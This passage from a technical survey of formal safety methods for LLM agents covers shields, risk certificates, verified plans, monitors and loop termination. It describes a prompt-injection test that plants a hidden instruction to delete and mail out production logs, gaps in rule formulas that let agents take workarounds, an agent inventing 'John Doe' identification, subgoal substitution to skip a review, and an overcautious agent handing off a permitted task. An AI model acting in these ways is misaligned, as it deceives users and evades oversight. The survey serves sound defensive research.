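Such a filter is a *shield*, a component that permits only certain actions in each state, whatever the agent proposes. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields for hardware too complex to verify. One example is a traffic-light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The controller may respond to pedestrians, the time of day and the weather, but a small added circuit can guarantee that the two roads never have green lights together. The circuit changes the controller's output only when that output would break a rule, so it works with any controller.

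*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. In one example, an agent learns to save energy while filling a 100-litre hot-water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. After opening or closing the inflow valve, the agent must wait at least three seconds before changing it again. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but if nobody draws water, up to 6 more litres could flow in before the agent may close it, which could make the tank overflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

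To build the shield, Alshiekh and colleagues find all the states from which the agent can still obey every rule, however the environment behaves. The shield permits every action that is certain to lead to another such state and blocks the rest. This set of states is therefore an invariant of the closed loop. Calculating the set requires a model of the tank but not of the agent.

A shield of this kind blocks any action that might make harm unavoidable, even if the chance is one in a billion. Permitting a small risk is difficult. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a button that always causes harm, and we accept a total risk of 50%. An agent that would press the button in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that would press whichever button it finds always causes harm. The shield observes only what happens in the room the agent enters, so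 it can't distinguish these agents and has to block at least one button for all of them. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* to prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on risk and leave alone every agent that stays within the limit. Baheri and Wei choose the guarantee and accept some unnecessary blocking.

### From a transcript to four facts

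A language model's next action can depend on its whole transcript, so the closed loop has no fixed, finite set of states. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a few true-or-false facts that engineers choose, a technique known as *predicate abstraction*. Their file-system sandbox uses four:

- The agent is in the protected directory.
- It has permission to write.
- It has confirmation for the change.
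- It has issued a destructive call.

These facts have 16 combinations, each of which is a state. The agent has six actions: read, write, delete, send, chmod (which changes permissions) and HALT. This gives 96 state-action pairs, which Baheri and Wei call *rows*. If a call's effect depends on its arguments, such as a file path, engineers have to split the call into several actions or add a fact.

The method makes four assumptions:

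1. Given the current facts and the action, the rest of the transcript makes no difference to the probabilities of what happens next.
2. Harm is permanent, so the system never leaves an unsafe state. Such a state is called *absorbing*.
3. HALT is always available. It hands control to a human and ends the episode safely.
4. A call has the same effects whichever model issues it.

### The worst possible controller

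Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm that any controller behind the shield can cause within k further calls from state s. It is 1 if harm has already occurred and 0 if the agent has halted. In every other state, V₀(s) is 0 and

Vₖ(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the maximum is over the actions a that the shield permits in s, the sum is over the possible next states s′, and P gives their probabilities.

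Suppose each delete has a 2% chance of causing harm and otherwise changes nothing, while the other calls are harmless. Then V₁ is 0.02, V₂ is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396, and V₁₀ is about 18.3%. If the shield forbids delete, all of these values are 0.

A controller that remembers its whole transcript or acts at random cannot exceed this maximum, because a call's outcome depends only on the call and the current facts. The calculation therefore covers every model, as the proof about PocketFlow does, and engineers can replace the model without recalculating. The calculation also includes probabilities for how the environment responds, which the proof does not.

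Other methods model the agent's habits as well as its environment. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a program-repair agent that searches the code 75% of the time after forming a hypothesis, a figure that may change with the next model. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) learns a similar combined model and uses it to intervene before an agent reaches an unsafe state. In household tasks, this reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Such predictions are useful for a familiar agent, but they don't bound the risk from a new one.

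### The cost of data

The probabilities P are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them by counting what followed each action in the logs. They then calculate how far the estimates could be from the truth. Suppose there are R rows to estimate, each with n samples and c possible outcomes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probabilities in every row are within

β = √((2/n) ln((2ᶜ − 2)R/δ))

of the observed frequencies. This distance is the sum of the differences over all the outcomes. For two outcomes, 100 rows and a 5% chance of failure, the logarithm is ln 4,000, or about 8.3. The radius β is then about 0.13 with 1,000 samples per row and 0.013 with 100,000, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data.

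With two outcomes, any probability that one gains, the other loses. A radius of 0.13 therefore means that harm may be up to 6.4 percentage points more likely than the logs suggest. The certificate repeats the calculation of V with the most harmful probabilities within the radius. If exactly 2% of the logged deletes caused harm, this gives:

| | Harm per delete | Harm within 10 calls |
|---|---|---|
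| True values | 2% | 18.3% |
| Limit from 100,000 samples | 2.6% | 23.5% |
| Limit from 1,000 samples | 8.4% | 58.6% |

The formula's upper bound is especially loose for rare events. After 1,000 deletes without harm, the bound on the probability of harm is still 6.4%. An exact calculation for zero events in 1,000, with the 5% split equally among the rows, would give about 0.8%.

The logging agent complicates the statistics because it reacts to what happens. If it stops using a tool after the first failure, for example, the number of samples depends on their outcomes. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n for each row before looking at the logs and use only the first n outcomes. If a row has too few samples, they allow any probabilities for its possible outcomes.

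The samples may also depend on each other. If the disk is nearly full and no fact records this, one failed write makes another more likely. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that such dependence can arise when agents observe only a simplified state. Both papers handle it with martingale inequalities, which do not require independent samples.

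### Checking the certificate against the truth

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells, where they knew the true probabilities. An agent has 16 moves to travel between opposite corners without entering a 3 × 3 block in the middle, and 16% of its moves slip. Without a shield, the worst controller enters the block almost every time.

They used 12,000 logged episodes to build a shield with a risk budget of 10%. Their algorithm starts by permitting every action, then forbids one at a time until the certified risk is within the budget. It prioritizes forbidding actions whose removal greatly reduces the risk and that an agent heading for the goal would rarely use.

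The resulting certificate was 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. An adversary that knew the worst permitted strategy entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes, and chance can explain the difference from the true value. Baheri and Wei then repeated the procedure with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below the certificate every time. At 95% confidence, the true risk could have exceeded the certificate in about five of every 100 sets, so the method is more conservative than necessary.

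This caution restricts the agent. The shield forbade 50.5% of the available state-action pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used the samples it discarded.

### A hazard absent from the logs

In the file-system sandbox, the agent must get confirmation before making a required change in the production directory. It can cause harm by writing or deleting there without confirmation, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either.

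For comparison, Baheri and Wei built a shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact. It assigned the unseen hazards zero probability, so it forbade nothing and certified zero risk, but an adversary caused harm every time. The shield they propose also certified zero risk, and the adversary never succeeded against it. It forbade only about 4 of the 96 pairs, and a competent agent still completed 99% of its tasks. Forbidding every pair that appeared fewer than ten times in the logs was equally safe but ruled out about 77 pairs.

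The robust shield can block a hazard that never appears in the logs because engineers list the possible outcomes of each call in advance. If a listed outcome is harmful and the logs contain too few samples, the method assumes the worst case. If the engineers leave a harmful outcome off the list, the guarantee fails.

### What 1,050 safe episodes show

Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind this shield without changing it. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were three small Qwen2.5 language models, each run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The table shows the scripted agent and the three language models at their less random setting.

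| Controller | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

Without the shield, the largest model carried out the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. With the shield, it tried to delete the logs in all 39, and every attempt was blocked. The middle model succeeded more often with the shield because, after a refusal, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. Ray (2026) explains in *What Can Be Enforced?* that blocking an action changes what an agent proposes next, so we may not be able to tell from an unguarded agent's logs how useful it will be with a guard.

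None of the seven controllers caused harm behind the shield in 1,050 episodes. This count alone gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.29% on their average rate of harm. The limit rises to 2% for any single controller, which ran only 150 episodes, and to about 1.1% for attacks, which made up only 273 of the episodes. These limits assume that future episodes resemble the tested ones, with the same models and the same hidden instruction.

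The certificate also covers stronger models and cleverer attacks, but only if its assumptions are true. The 1,050 episodes are weak evidence for those assumptions, because every episode took place in a sandbox that Baheri and Wei built. A real file system may contain hazards that four facts cannot describe.

### When the facts leave something out

Suppose an agent creates a link from a temporary folder to the production directory. Deleting files through this link destroys production data, but if no fact records the link, the shield treats the call as an ordinary deletion of temporary files.

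Baheri and Wei calculate how much such hidden history can add to the risk bound. Let η be the most that earlier events can change the probabilities of the next state, measured in the same way as β. In each step, hidden history can move at most η/2 of the probability towards harm, so over T steps it adds at most Tη/2 to the bound. For 30 steps and η = 0.01, this is 0.15, which is more than the whole 10% budget in the grid experiment. In the link example, deleting is harmless without the link and certain to cause harm with it, so η is 2. The added amount is then at least 1, so the bound gives no information about the risk.

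To look for hidden history, Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state depended on the previous state as well as on the current state and action. They found no dependence on the previous state in any of the 15 sandbox rows with enough data. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected a dependence in 4 of 7 rows. The test can therefore expose an inadequate list of facts, but they stress that passing it does not prove a list is adequate. It could miss a link that the agent created several steps earlier, and if the agent that produced the logs never creates links, the logs contain no trace of the problem.

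The test is also too coarse to establish a small η. To keep the penalty for ten calls down to 0.01, η must be at most 0.002. With the numbers used above, estimating probabilities to that precision takes about 4 million samples per row for each history compared.

The facts also have to be correct. Software can reliably record whether someone has confirmed a change, but an imperfect classifier usually has to judge whether a message contains confidential data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two messages that have a 45% and a 25% probability of mentioning a confidential project. A monitor that rounds each probability to "no" lets the agent send both. But the probability that at least one mentions the project is about 59% if the two are independent, and can be as high as 70% if they are not. The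 paper's method calculates upper limits on such probabilities over a whole series of tool calls, without assuming independence.

### How forgetting can destroy a certificate

A certificate can be false if the analysis leaves out history that affects the environment. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, show that omitting history that affects the agent's proposals can make a certificate impossible to obtain, even if the analysis still covers every proposal the agent might make.

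Their proof uses a small abstract example, which we can picture as two computers. One holds public documents, which are safe to publish but not to delete. The other holds temporary files with passwords in them, which are safe to delete but not to publish. An agent previously told to publish proposes only publishing, and one previously told to clean up proposes only deleting. The software around the agent has to carry out whatever the agent proposes.

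If we keep track of the instructions, we can prove that the publishing agent is safe forever on the first computer and the cleaning agent is safe forever on the second. Otherwise, we have to allow for both proposals on both computers. Each computer then has a proposal that causes harm, so we can't certify safety on either computer.

Zhong and Zhu prove that forgetting history does no harm exactly when, for every state and proposal, a single response is safe under all the histories we no longer distinguish. Baheri and Wei's shield also doesn't use the agent's reasons for a proposal, but it always has such a response because it can halt.

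### Safe forever by stalling

A response that is always safe may not get anything done, so Zhong and Zhu calculate two sets of situations. In the larger set, the software can keep the system safe forever. In the smaller one, it can also guarantee that the task will be finished and confirmed within some number of steps. That number is a progress measure because it must fall at every step, whatever the agent and the environment do. In a situation that belongs only to the larger set, the software may have to stall forever to keep the system safe.

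The tests used tasks that required two, four or six updates to a database with two servers. Only one server is in charge at any time, and the software must send each update to that server and ensure that it takes effect exactly once. The software can also hold an update back. The first attempt at an update may fail silently, but the second always works. With full information, a task with L updates therefore takes at most 2L attempts.

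Language models proposed the updates. Zhong and Zhu replayed the same proposals under four conditions. Each condition had 450 episodes, and the table covers the 428 in which the proposals fitted the task.

| What the software lacks | Safety violations | Tasks finished | Tasks confirmed as finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| Information about which server is in charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
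| Access to one of the servers | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| A check that each update took effect | 0 | 410 | Cannot confirm any |

In the second row, sending an update to server A or B is safe only if that server is in charge. Holding the update back is the only safe choice whichever server is in charge, so the software never breaks a rule and never finishes a task. This result follows from the design, because Zhong and Zhu programmed the software not to guess and ended the episode when it stalled. In the last two rows, most tasks finished because the missing server or check happened not to matter, but the software could not have guaranteed this in advance.

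Baheri and Wei's certificate can't detect stalling either. It bounds only the probability of harm, whereas the pendulum's reach-avoid supermartingales also covered reaching the target. A shield that permits only HALT therefore gets a certificate of zero risk. Their algorithm tries to keep a route to the goal open but doesn't guarantee one. Even with a route open, the smallest language model at its least random setting began every episode with a forbidden call, never completed a task and always halted safely.

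A better shield would not solve this problem in general. Ray proves that a gate that checks each action before it happens, and never interferes with an agent that obeys the rules, can enforce only safety properties. For example, it cannot enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the gate permits the payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and the gate cannot reverse the payment. If the gate blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have sent the confirmation.

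## An airline service agent: plans verified before the first tool call

A gate can block a forbidden call, but the customer who wants to cancel a flight still needs an answer. If the agent can't find a permitted way to continue, blocking the call only turns a violation into a failed task.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that handle requests at a simulated airline and a simulated shop. One version of the agent acted directly, while in another the same language model also checked each proposed tool call against the company's rules and sent back its objections so that the agent could try again. Checking multiplied the number of tokens per task by 2.0 to 2.8, and the agents rarely recovered from a refusal. With checking, the larger of the two models completed 23.3% of the airline tasks, about as many as without it (22.7%), but it broke a rule in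 every task it completed. In separate runs at the shop, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased success only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 brought no further gain.

Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals, yet most completed tasks still involved violations. The software let an agent's last proposal through after three refusals in a row, but this happened in only 28 of 1,980 checked episodes, so the checker probably missed many violations that a later audit found. The most common kind was invented data. In one unchecked run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this as identification.

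The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that nobody has independently replicated the study, and both models were small. A better checker may also reduce the success rate less. In *VerAct*, Nguyen replaced the language-model checker with a symbolic one and reports 80.1% success with no violations over 28,080 episodes, though on different tasks.

### A plan for cancelling a reservation

In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a plan, and a verifier checks it against the airline's rules before the agent calls any tools.

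The plan is a *guarded transition system* whose states are the stages of a procedure. Each transition leads from one state to another and performs at most one action, such as a tool call. A transition can have a *guard*, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true before the agent may take the transition. The plan ends either in an accepting state, where the task is done, or in a halting state, where the agent can't safely continue.

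Here is a plan for cancelling a reservation, with a mistake in it:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Look up the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | Calculate the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | None | DO_CANCEL if the result is at most 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancel the reservation | DONE |

The airline also forbids cancelling a reservation after the passenger has flown any part of it. The plan never checks this, and the cancellation tool doesn't either, so an agent that followed the plan could cancel a partly used reservation.

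### Three checks

Every tool has a *contract*, with a precondition P on its inputs and a postcondition Q on its results. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number.

For each state s, the verifier works out a condition Σ(s) that covers all the values the plan's variables can have there. This is Floyd's method of attaching a proposition to each connection in a flowchart. If a transition from s has guard g and calls tool a with inputs v, the condition after the call is Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Q, where ∧ means "and". If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their conditions with "or". It then checks three things:

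1. **Tool contracts.** Every call meets its precondition: Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v).
2. **Progress.** For every state s that does not end the plan, some values satisfy Σ(s), so the plan can reach s. If the transitions out of s have guards g₁ to gₙ, at least one guard is always true: Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.
3. **Policy compliance.** Every rule is true of the complete list of calls on every path through the plan.

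The rule about flown flights, with c′ ≺ c meaning that call c′ comes before call c, is

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true.

The formula requires that before every cancellation, the agent has checked the same reservation and found that the passenger has not flown any of it. The verifier, which uses Dafny, keeps a log of calls along each path. On the path to DONE, the log contains one cancellation and no check, so the formula is false. The verifier rejects the plan and reports the violated rule. The language model receives this message and revises the plan, with up to eight retries in the main experiments.

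The repaired plan has a new state, CHECK_FLOWN, after LOOKUP. The formula requires both that the call is made and that its result is true, so the plan has to branch on the result and go to NOT_PERMITTED if the passenger has already flown.

Long procedures are harder to write correctly as a single plan, so Soteria also has a library of verified *sub-plans*, such as one for cancellations and one for refunds. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier can then check the larger plan using only the sub-plan's contract. On airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

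### No dead ends, and no loops

The second check rules out dead ends. Suppose the plan went to DO_CANCEL if the booking was less than 24 hours old and to NOT_PERMITTED if it was more than 24 hours old. A booking made exactly 24 hours ago would satisfy neither guard, and the plan would be stuck. The check finds this gap without running the plan.

But a system without dead ends can still run forever. For example, a plan might look up a flight's status and repeat the lookup whenever the status is unknown. Every state is reachable and one of the two guards is always true, so the plan meets both conditions for progress, but it never ends if the status stays unknown.

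Soteria excludes such plans by a separate restriction, described in an appendix. It rejects any plan that can return to an earlier state, because the verification method requires plans without cycles. A verified plan therefore cannot loop forever, and its progress measure is the largest number of transitions that can remain before it ends. In the repaired cancellation plan, this number is 5 at LOOKUP and falls through 4, 3, 2 and 1 to 0 at DONE.

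This guarantee is about the plan, and the agent can still fail to finish for several reasons:

- A tool may never respond, or may keep returning errors. After an error, the agent stays in the same state and tries again.
- The model may keep proposing forbidden calls. Each refusal leaves the measure unchanged.
- The model writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation, and nothing limits the number of turns. In the experiments, a cap of 100 steps ended each task.

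*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) also checks plans before the first tool call, but it allows loops. Its plans are short programs in a restricted form of Python. A tool translates each program into a finite model in which every round of a loop may lead to another round or to the exit. A model checker then tests formulas such as AF(done), which means that every path eventually reaches the end. Taken literally, this formula is false for any plan with such a loop, because one path in the model stays in the loop forever. Proving that the plan ends therefore requires assuming that the loop ends. Soteria's ban on cycles avoids this problem, but it also rules out plans that need to wait and try again.

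### Obligations that come due later

Some rules require an action afterwards. One of Soteria's rules for file work is that an agent must read a file back after writing it:

∀c: Write. ∃c′: Read. c ≺ c′ ∧ c′.path = c.path.

A gate that judges one call at a time cannot enforce this, as Ray proved, but Soteria's verifier has the whole plan, and every path through it ends. It can therefore check at each end state whether a later read followed every write. "Eventually" has become "before the plan ends", which a finite log can settle. (The rule doesn't require the agent to do anything if the file turns out to be wrong.)

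Nikolaou and colleagues tested similar obligations with an agent that handles security alerts. Under one rule, the agent must resolve or escalate any incident ticket it opens. They wrote seven rules and one unsafe plan for each. Their model checker rejected all seven plans, whereas a comparison system that judged each call separately rejected one. This result was expected, since they chose rules that such a system can't express.

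Obligations can also come from the customer's request. A plan that went straight to NOT_PERMITTED would pass all three of Soteria's checks, because it makes no calls that could break a rule. To reject such plans, Nikolaou and colleagues have a language model extract the required actions from the request and turn them into formulas. The model identified exactly the right actions in 85 of 97 benchmark tasks. In the other 12, a plan could satisfy the formulas without doing what the customer asked, or do what the customer asked and still fail the formulas.

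### When the agent leaves the plan

The agent that carries out the plan is also a language model and may not follow it. Some plans still fail a check when the retries run out, and Soteria then uses the best one it has. A *monitor* therefore checks every tool call. It tests the tool's precondition, adds the proposed call to the log and evaluates the rules on the extended log. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it. After a permitted call, it tests the tool's postcondition and aborts the task if that is false, because the verifier relied on a false contract.

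Soteria also gives the agent the rest of the plan, which an ordinary shield does not. If the agent tries to cancel a reservation without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message that the agent must call No-Flown first. The agent also has a flowchart of the remaining steps, which shrinks as results arrive. For example, if the booking is 26 hours old, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears.

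The flowchart is only advice, so the agent may take any action that breaks no rule. He and colleagues also describe a strict mode that permits only transitions in the plan. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode would block the harmless lookup during the cancellation.

The monitor does not check obligations, such as reading a file back, until the task ends. If the agent writes a file and then runs out of steps, the monitor can report the missing read but cannot make it happen.

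### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 50 airline tasks, 114 shop tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long procedures with files, documents and other software. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. The table gives the success rate of the best alternative (the unguarded model or one of three existing guardrail systems), followed by Soteria's.

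| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria broke no rules in any of these runs, which He and colleagues call 100% conformance. Its average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 27.5% for the best alternatives.

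On the airline and shop tasks, Soteria completed more tasks than the unguarded models, even when rule violations are not counted. One reason is that the unguarded models were often too cautious. In one shop task, Opus found the customer, the order and the product, then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. Soteria's plan specifies which change the agent should make and when.

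On Toolathlon, the best model succeeded in only 8 of 43 tasks. Opus completed 13 without guardrails, but only 5 without a violation. Haiku completed 7 without guardrails and 4 with Soteria. Both models completed fewer tasks when the rules were enforced. Whether this is a good trade depends on how serious the violations were. Deleting a customer's data is worse than failing to list a folder before writing to it, but each counts as one violation.

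The size of the gain on the other tasks is uncertain for three reasons:

- **The models ran at low effort.** According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 runs at high effort by default. Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.6 vs 4.5 Benchmarks (Explained)* gives its score on the shop benchmark as 91.9%, whereas the unguarded model completed only 53.5% in Soteria's tests. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but a stronger baseline would leave less room for improvement.
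- **The main results come from single runs.** He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three planning retries. Soteria averaged 50.8% and the best alternative 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The difference in violations was clearer, at none per run against 4.4.
- **Verifying the plans added little by itself.** On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 44% with unverified plans and 46% with verified ones. Sub-plans raised this to 50%, and the monitor to 60%. For Gemini, verification made no difference, and the monitor raised success from 38% to 62%. No test combined the monitor with unverified plans, so we don't know how much of the gain requires verification.

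Planning also made airline tasks more expensive. The average cost per task rose from 32 cents to 80 with Opus and from 2 cents to 13 with Gemini, because the model writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and there Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded models. With Opus, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43.

### Conformance to which rules?

The monitor enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues use to count violations. For rules that a single call can break, a count of zero therefore mainly confirms that the monitor works. Whether the agent follows the airline's policy depends on how well the formulas express that policy.

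A language model drafted the formulas, and He and colleagues checked them by hand against each clause of the policy. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. They also corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so some rules reflect mistakes they found on the test tasks, an advantage a new airline would not have at first.

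The published formulas still leave gaps. In one run, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class because the policy lets business passengers cancel. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but their 24 airline rules don't exclude it. An agent can upgrade the reservation, look it up again, confirm that the passenger has flown none of it and cancel, without violating any of them. Another rule sets compensation at 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one. Its formula accepts either amount in both cases, so three passengers on a delayed flight could get 300 dollars instead of 150. At the shop, the formula for authentication requires only that some customer lookup come before any change, so looking up "John Doe" would satisfy it.

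Automatic checks can find a different sort of mistake, such as a rule that refers to an input the tool doesn't have. *NOMOS* (2026) compares machine-written rules with the names in the tools' published descriptions. It repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. This comparison can't catch a wrong amount of compensation, because the formula is well formed and only a reader of the policy would notice the error.

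### Goals that change during the task

An agent may also need to change its plan halfway through. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, consider agents that set their own subgoals as they work. In one example, an agent has to find out why a software release failed. It is allowed to select an unreviewed version and to direct customers to the selected version, but a review must take place between these two steps. If the agent replaces its goal with "the production system responds", it can skip the review while taking only actions that are individually permitted.

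The system checks every new subgoal before the agent can act on it. The subgoal may allow only sequences of actions that the rest of the original task also allows. Completing the subgoal and any remaining work must also achieve the goal above it. If the task's rules or the relevant facts change, the agent needs a new authorisation.

Zhu and Wang prove two theorems. The first is the invariant that no authorised action takes the agent outside the original task or into a forbidden state. It assumes, among other things, that every protected action passes through the checker and that the model of each action's effects is accurate. The second is that if the checker accepts the original goal as complete, then the required final condition is true. Neither theorem guarantees that the agent will find a workable plan or ever finish, so an agent that endlessly replaces one acceptable subgoal with another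 satisfies both.

The researchers tested the system on 48 pairs of cases. In each pair, one case had an acceptable change of goal and the other had a change that strayed from the task. The system prevented every forbidden state and completed all 48 acceptable cases. The researchers wrote the changes of goal themselves, in small domains where a program can list every possible sequence of actions. A customer's request in ordinary language has no such list, and the theorems apply only after someone has translated the request into a structured task and approved the translation.

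## Generate-and-check loops: when a language-model agent may stop

Soteria's language model writes a plan. If a verifier rejects the plan, it gives a reason and the model revises, up to eight times. Many other agents run in the same kind of loop. A coding agent edits a program until its tests pass, and a writing agent revises a draft until a second model finds no more problems.

A developer who claims that such a loop "converges" may mean any of three things:

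1. The loop halts.
2. It halts at a result that the checker accepts.
3. The accepted result is what the user wanted.

Each claim needs its own argument, and a proof of the first does not establish the other two.

### A limit on rounds

The first claim is easy to guarantee. Suppose the loop may run for at most N rounds, and let V = N − t, where t is the number of rounds so far. V falls by 1 in every round, whatever the model writes and however the checker responds, and the loop stops when V reaches 0. V is therefore a progress measure, but only toward the end of the N rounds. Similarly, if the storeroom agent switches itself off after 20 steps, it always halts, even if ten boxes are still on the wrong shelves.

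*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) studies a loop in which one model drafts an answer from retrieved documents and another criticises it. The paper proves that the loop halts within its maximum number of rounds, whatever the drafts contain. The proof is the argument about V. The round counter rises by 1 each time, and no setting can switch off the rule that stops the loop at the maximum. An early version of the project made a much stronger claim, that each revision is a *contraction*, a function that shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor. By a theorem of Stefan Banach, applying a contraction repeatedly leads to one fixed point from any start, which here would be a final draft. Shrivastava dropped this claim. Nobody has shown that a language model shrinks distances in this way, and the same model can return different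 text for the same input.

We then need experiments to find out whether the drafts themselves settle down. Shrivastava turned each draft into a list of 384 numbers, so that drafts with similar meanings have similar lists, and measured the distance between consecutive drafts. On 60 test questions, the distance fell on average from round to round, but it fell in every round in only about 5% of runs. Even a steady fall would not prove that the drafts settle. A point that moves round a circle in steps of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … keeps circling forever, because the steps add up to an infinite distance. A contraction rules this out because each step is smaller than the previous one by at least a fixed factor.

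Small changes between drafts can still be a useful signal to stop. One version of the loop halts when two distances in a row are below 0.06. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so it halted after the fourth draft instead of the sixth. Over all 60 questions, this rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, and the answers scored almost the same.

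Returning the first draft saved 86% and scored 0.700, slightly higher than the 0.670 for six rounds. Picking each run's best draft in hindsight would have scored 0.785, but none of the stopping signals could identify that draft. The questions had short answers, which left little for revision to improve, and a small language model did the scoring. Even so, a draft that has stopped changing is not always the best one.

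### How published agents stop

Qin Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, proves a similar theorem in a formal language for describing agents. An agent with a limit of n steps ends within n rounds, provided that every call to a model or tool returns. A server that never responds would violate this assumption, so each call needs its own time limit. The proof also assumes that each round starts at most one further round. If every round could start two, a limit of 20 would allow 2²⁰ − 1 rounds, which is more than a million. An ordinary agent loop meets this condition, so the theorem also limits its cost. At one cent per round, an agent with a limit of 20 costs at most 20 cents.

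Agents do not always have such a limit. In 663 configuration files from GitHub, Qin Liu found six ways to stop an agent other than giving it an explicit "terminate" action:

- a limit on iterations, which appeared in 86 files
- a limit on the turns of a conversation
- a particular phrase in the model's output
- code inside the agent framework
- an end node in a workflow graph
- a ban on passing the task to another agent

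A checking tool based on the formal language then examined 835 agent configurations. In 483 of them, the model had no "terminate" action. Of these, 300 relied on the framework's code to stop, 95 could stop only by running out of rounds, and 88 had no visible way to stop.

The 88 agents may still stop, because a configuration file may describe only part of an agent. Qin Liu inspected 50 of the tool's error reports, which covered various kinds of problem. In 23 of them, other code or settings supplied what the file lacked. The 95 agents stop if their calls return, but they stop the same way whether or not they have finished the task.

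### Four stages and the 4/δ bound

The second claim needs an assumption about how often the model succeeds. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) consider a loop that produces a verified program in four stages. The model writes the code, gets it to compile, finds loop invariants, and gets an automatic solver to confirm the proof. They assume that each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, regardless of earlier outcomes. After a failure, the model tries the same stage again.

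Let M be the mean number of attempts at one stage. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − δ it leaves the model where it started. Therefore

M = 1 + (1 − δ)M, which gives M = 1/δ.

Four stages take 4/δ attempts on average. This is about 13.3 attempts if δ is 0.3, 8 if it is 0.5, and 5 if it is 0.8.

The supermartingale argument used for the pendulum gives the same answer. The number of stages left starts at 4 and falls by δ per attempt on average, so the mean number of attempts is 4/δ. Unlike N − t, the number of stages left reaches 0 only when the solver accepts the program.

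The mean is a poor choice for a time limit. With δ = 0.5, about 36% of runs need more than the mean of 8 attempts, and the smallest limit that fewer than 1% of runs exceed is 17. The paper's formula for such probabilities is wrong. For δ = 0.5, it gives a probability of at most 50% that a run needs more than four attempts. The true probability is 15/16, or about 94%, because a run finishes in four attempts only if every stage succeeds on the first try.

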